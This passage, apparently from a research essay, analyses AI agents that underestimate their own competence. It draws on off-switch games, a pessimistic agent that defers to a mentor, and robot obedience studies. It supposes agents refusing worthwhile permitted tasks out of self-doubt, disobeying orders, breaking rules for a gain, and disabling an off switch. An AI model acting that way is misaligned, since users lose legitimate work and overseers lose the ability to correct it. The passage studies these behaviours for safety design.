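A third mistake is to lower the threshold at which the agent accepts a task when the problem is that it underestimates its chance of success. This works only if every estimate is too low by the same amount. In the project example, the agent succeeds at 95% of steps but believes it succeeds at 90%, and it can take a sure 0.5 points instead of starting. Projects of up to 13 steps are worth starting, but to make the agent accept them all, its developers would have to lower its threshold from 50% to about 25%. The agent would then also prefer a lottery with a 26% chance of winning 1 point to the sure 0.5, because it doesn't underestimate its chances in lotteries.

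The lower threshold does more harm if the estimate improves later. Once the agent learns that it succeeds at 95% of steps, it accepts projects of up to 27 steps. It completes only a quarter of the longest ones, so on those it gives up a sure 0.5 points for an average of 0.25. Either correction alone would have made the agent accept the right projects, but with both it also accepts projects it should decline.

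The opposite mistake, trying to correct the forecasts of an agent that is only risk averse, is harmless but useless.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Where trials are too dangerous, an agent may be able to learn from someone else's actions. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a mentor, which could be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent collects its most probable models of the world until they cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the policy whose worst result across these models is best. A larger share brings in less likely models, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

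At each step, the agent also decides whether to let the mentor act. It picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to how probable it considers them, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It asks the mentor to act if this estimate exceeds its pessimistic estimate of how well it would do itself by more than a random margin. Suppose estimates run from 0 to 1, the mentor's is 0.8 and the agent's is 0.3. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent asks the mentor 25% of the time.

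Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for a broad class of events, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will almost certainly never be the first to cause one, even if they don't specify which event worries them. The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses. No computer could run the ideal agent exactly.

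The amount of pessimism matters. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which Gaskett found that planning for the worst case did more harm than good. Gaskett instead assumed that the agent would, with some probability, take the worst action at each later step, much like the self-distrust in the model of anxiety described earlier.

Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic about the world but not about its own later choices, because it chooses its whole policy itself. A mentor can therefore help by, for example, crossing a bridge safely, which shows the agent that the bridge will hold. But an agent that doubts its own skill learns only that someone can finish a rewrite when it watches an expert do it.

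If an agent underestimates its future competence, a mentor could make the problem worse by taking over every task the agent doubts it can do. To avoid this, the mentor would sometimes have to hand a task back, forcing the agent to attempt it.

### Does self-doubt make an agent defer to people?

An agent's uncertainty about what people want can give it a reason to accept human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action that might help or harm a person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

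Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the person would value the action at 10 points and a 40% chance that they would value it at −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, proposing the action is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, because they will stop the robot whenever the action would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working. Like Good's theorem, this argument depends on somebody using the information well. If the person makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, proposing the action is worth only 2 points, no more than acting immediately.

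Now suppose the robot knows what the person wants but doubts its own skill. It thinks it has a 60% chance of completing a rewrite worth 10 points and a 40% chance of causing a failure worth −10. Acting is again worth 2 points. But if the person knows no more than the robot about how the work will go, they will give permission based on the same 60% estimate, so asking is also worth 2 points. The robot gains by asking only if the person knows more about its ability than it does, for example from having seen its earlier work.

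An agent that firmly underestimates itself may not ask for approval. If it is certain that its chance of success is 30%, it values the rewrite at −4 points. Because a person might wrongly approve the rewrite, the agent expects that asking would only make things worse, so it declines without proposing it. If its true chance is 70%, the rewrite was worth 4 points, and the person never had the chance to approve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where a robot with a low estimate, little uncertainty and a fallible supervisor may prefer to switch itself off.

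They conclude that overconfident agents will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be ineffective. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to ask but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a very uncertain robot as having a strong incentive to ask but being too inefficient to be useful.

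Self-doubt can also make an agent disobey out of caution. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes (*Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017). They define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward it earns, on average, by following its own judgement instead of the orders. If someone orders the software agent to do a rewrite worth 7 points and it applies the workaround worth 4 instead, its autonomy advantage is −3.

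It matters which skill an agent doubts. Doubting its ability to work out what people want gives it a reason to follow their orders, while doubting its ability to write code gives it a reason to refuse an order to write some.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well by using its own judgement as by always obeying. But if its model leaves out something the person cares about, it obeys less than it should and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. They recommend that robots err towards obedience until their models are more reliable.

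Their method for detecting a bad model could also help with self-doubt. The robot obeys a first batch of orders, ten in their simulations, and checks whether it would have chosen the same actions based on each order alone. If it often would have chosen differently, it concludes that its model is probably missing something and keeps obeying. Similarly, an agent could carry out its first few dozen assignments even if it expected to fail, and compare its forecasts with the results before it is allowed to decline any. This would be safe only if the early assignments could do little damage.

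### Keeping the error on purpose

Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately preserve predictor-policy incoherence. Larger models are better at almost everything, but developers may want them to lack certain dangerous abilities. Developers could choose training data that makes a model act like a powerful agent that is wrong about which complicated plans it could complete. Douglas and colleagues did not test this idea.

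The strongest argument for the idea is that it doesn't require anyone to foresee the danger. An agent that expects long plans to fail has little reason to start one, including a harmful one its developers never imagined. An explicit limit has to specify what it forbids, and Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent because nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex world.

An agent that underestimates itself also has less reason to get around a limit. If a rule restricts the software agent to a workaround worth 4 points when a rewrite is worth 7, an agent that knows both values can see that breaking the rule would gain it 3 points. An agent that underestimates itself and values the rewrite at only 3 points sees no gain in breaking the rule.

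But an agent that holds back only because it underestimates itself will stop once that belief is corrected, which could easily happen by accident. In the three-card game, one round of retraining on the agent's own games removed the underestimate, and developers routinely train language models on the models' own outputs. Experience can also correct the belief. The agent that gave itself a 20% chance of being good at rewrites began choosing them after one success, so its restraint could end if a user ordered a single rewrite and it went well.

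The agent would have had the ability all along, but developers who judged it by the projects it chose to attempt would have underestimated it and might not have prepared other safeguards.

The false belief also discourages useful long projects as much as harmful ones, and it does little to prevent harm that takes a single step, such as disabling an off switch. An agent that distrusts its future self could even rush into such a step before its later self could spoil the plan.

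Developers could instead give the agent an accurate self-estimate and limit its actions explicitly. Suppose the software agent must get permission before any rewrite. It reports a 70% chance of success, and a person compares the rewrite's 7 points with the workaround's 4 and decides. The limit still applies after the agent succeeds or is trained further. If the agent can't access the live program until somebody grants access, the limit doesn't depend on what the agent expects. Developers can also see that each refusal loses 3 points on average and judge whether the limit is worth keeping, whereas the refusals of an agent that underestimates itself make the tasks look too hard.

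This approach doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to forbid, and the agent may still see a benefit in breaking the rules. Uncertainty about what people want could give it a reason to accept them. Caution about unfamiliar situations could cover some of the dangers the rules miss. Neither requires the agent to be wrong about its own skill. Cohen and Hutter's agent, for instance, doesn't need to believe the worst case is likely, because its pessimism lies in how it chooses. Developers could treat skill the same way by leaving the agent's forecast of success at 70% and requiring a 95% chance before any step it can't undo.

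An underestimate is still sometimes best left alone. Correcting it gains nothing if the agent would make the same choices anyway, and very little for a project like the 13-step one, where the mistaken refusal loses 0.013 points. It may also be wise to wait if the only informative trials could do permanent damage, or if the agent can already do harm and its developers have not yet put limits in place. In the second case, the developers should measure the agent's actual ability under controlled conditions and set limits to match, since ordinary use or further training could remove the underestimate at any time.
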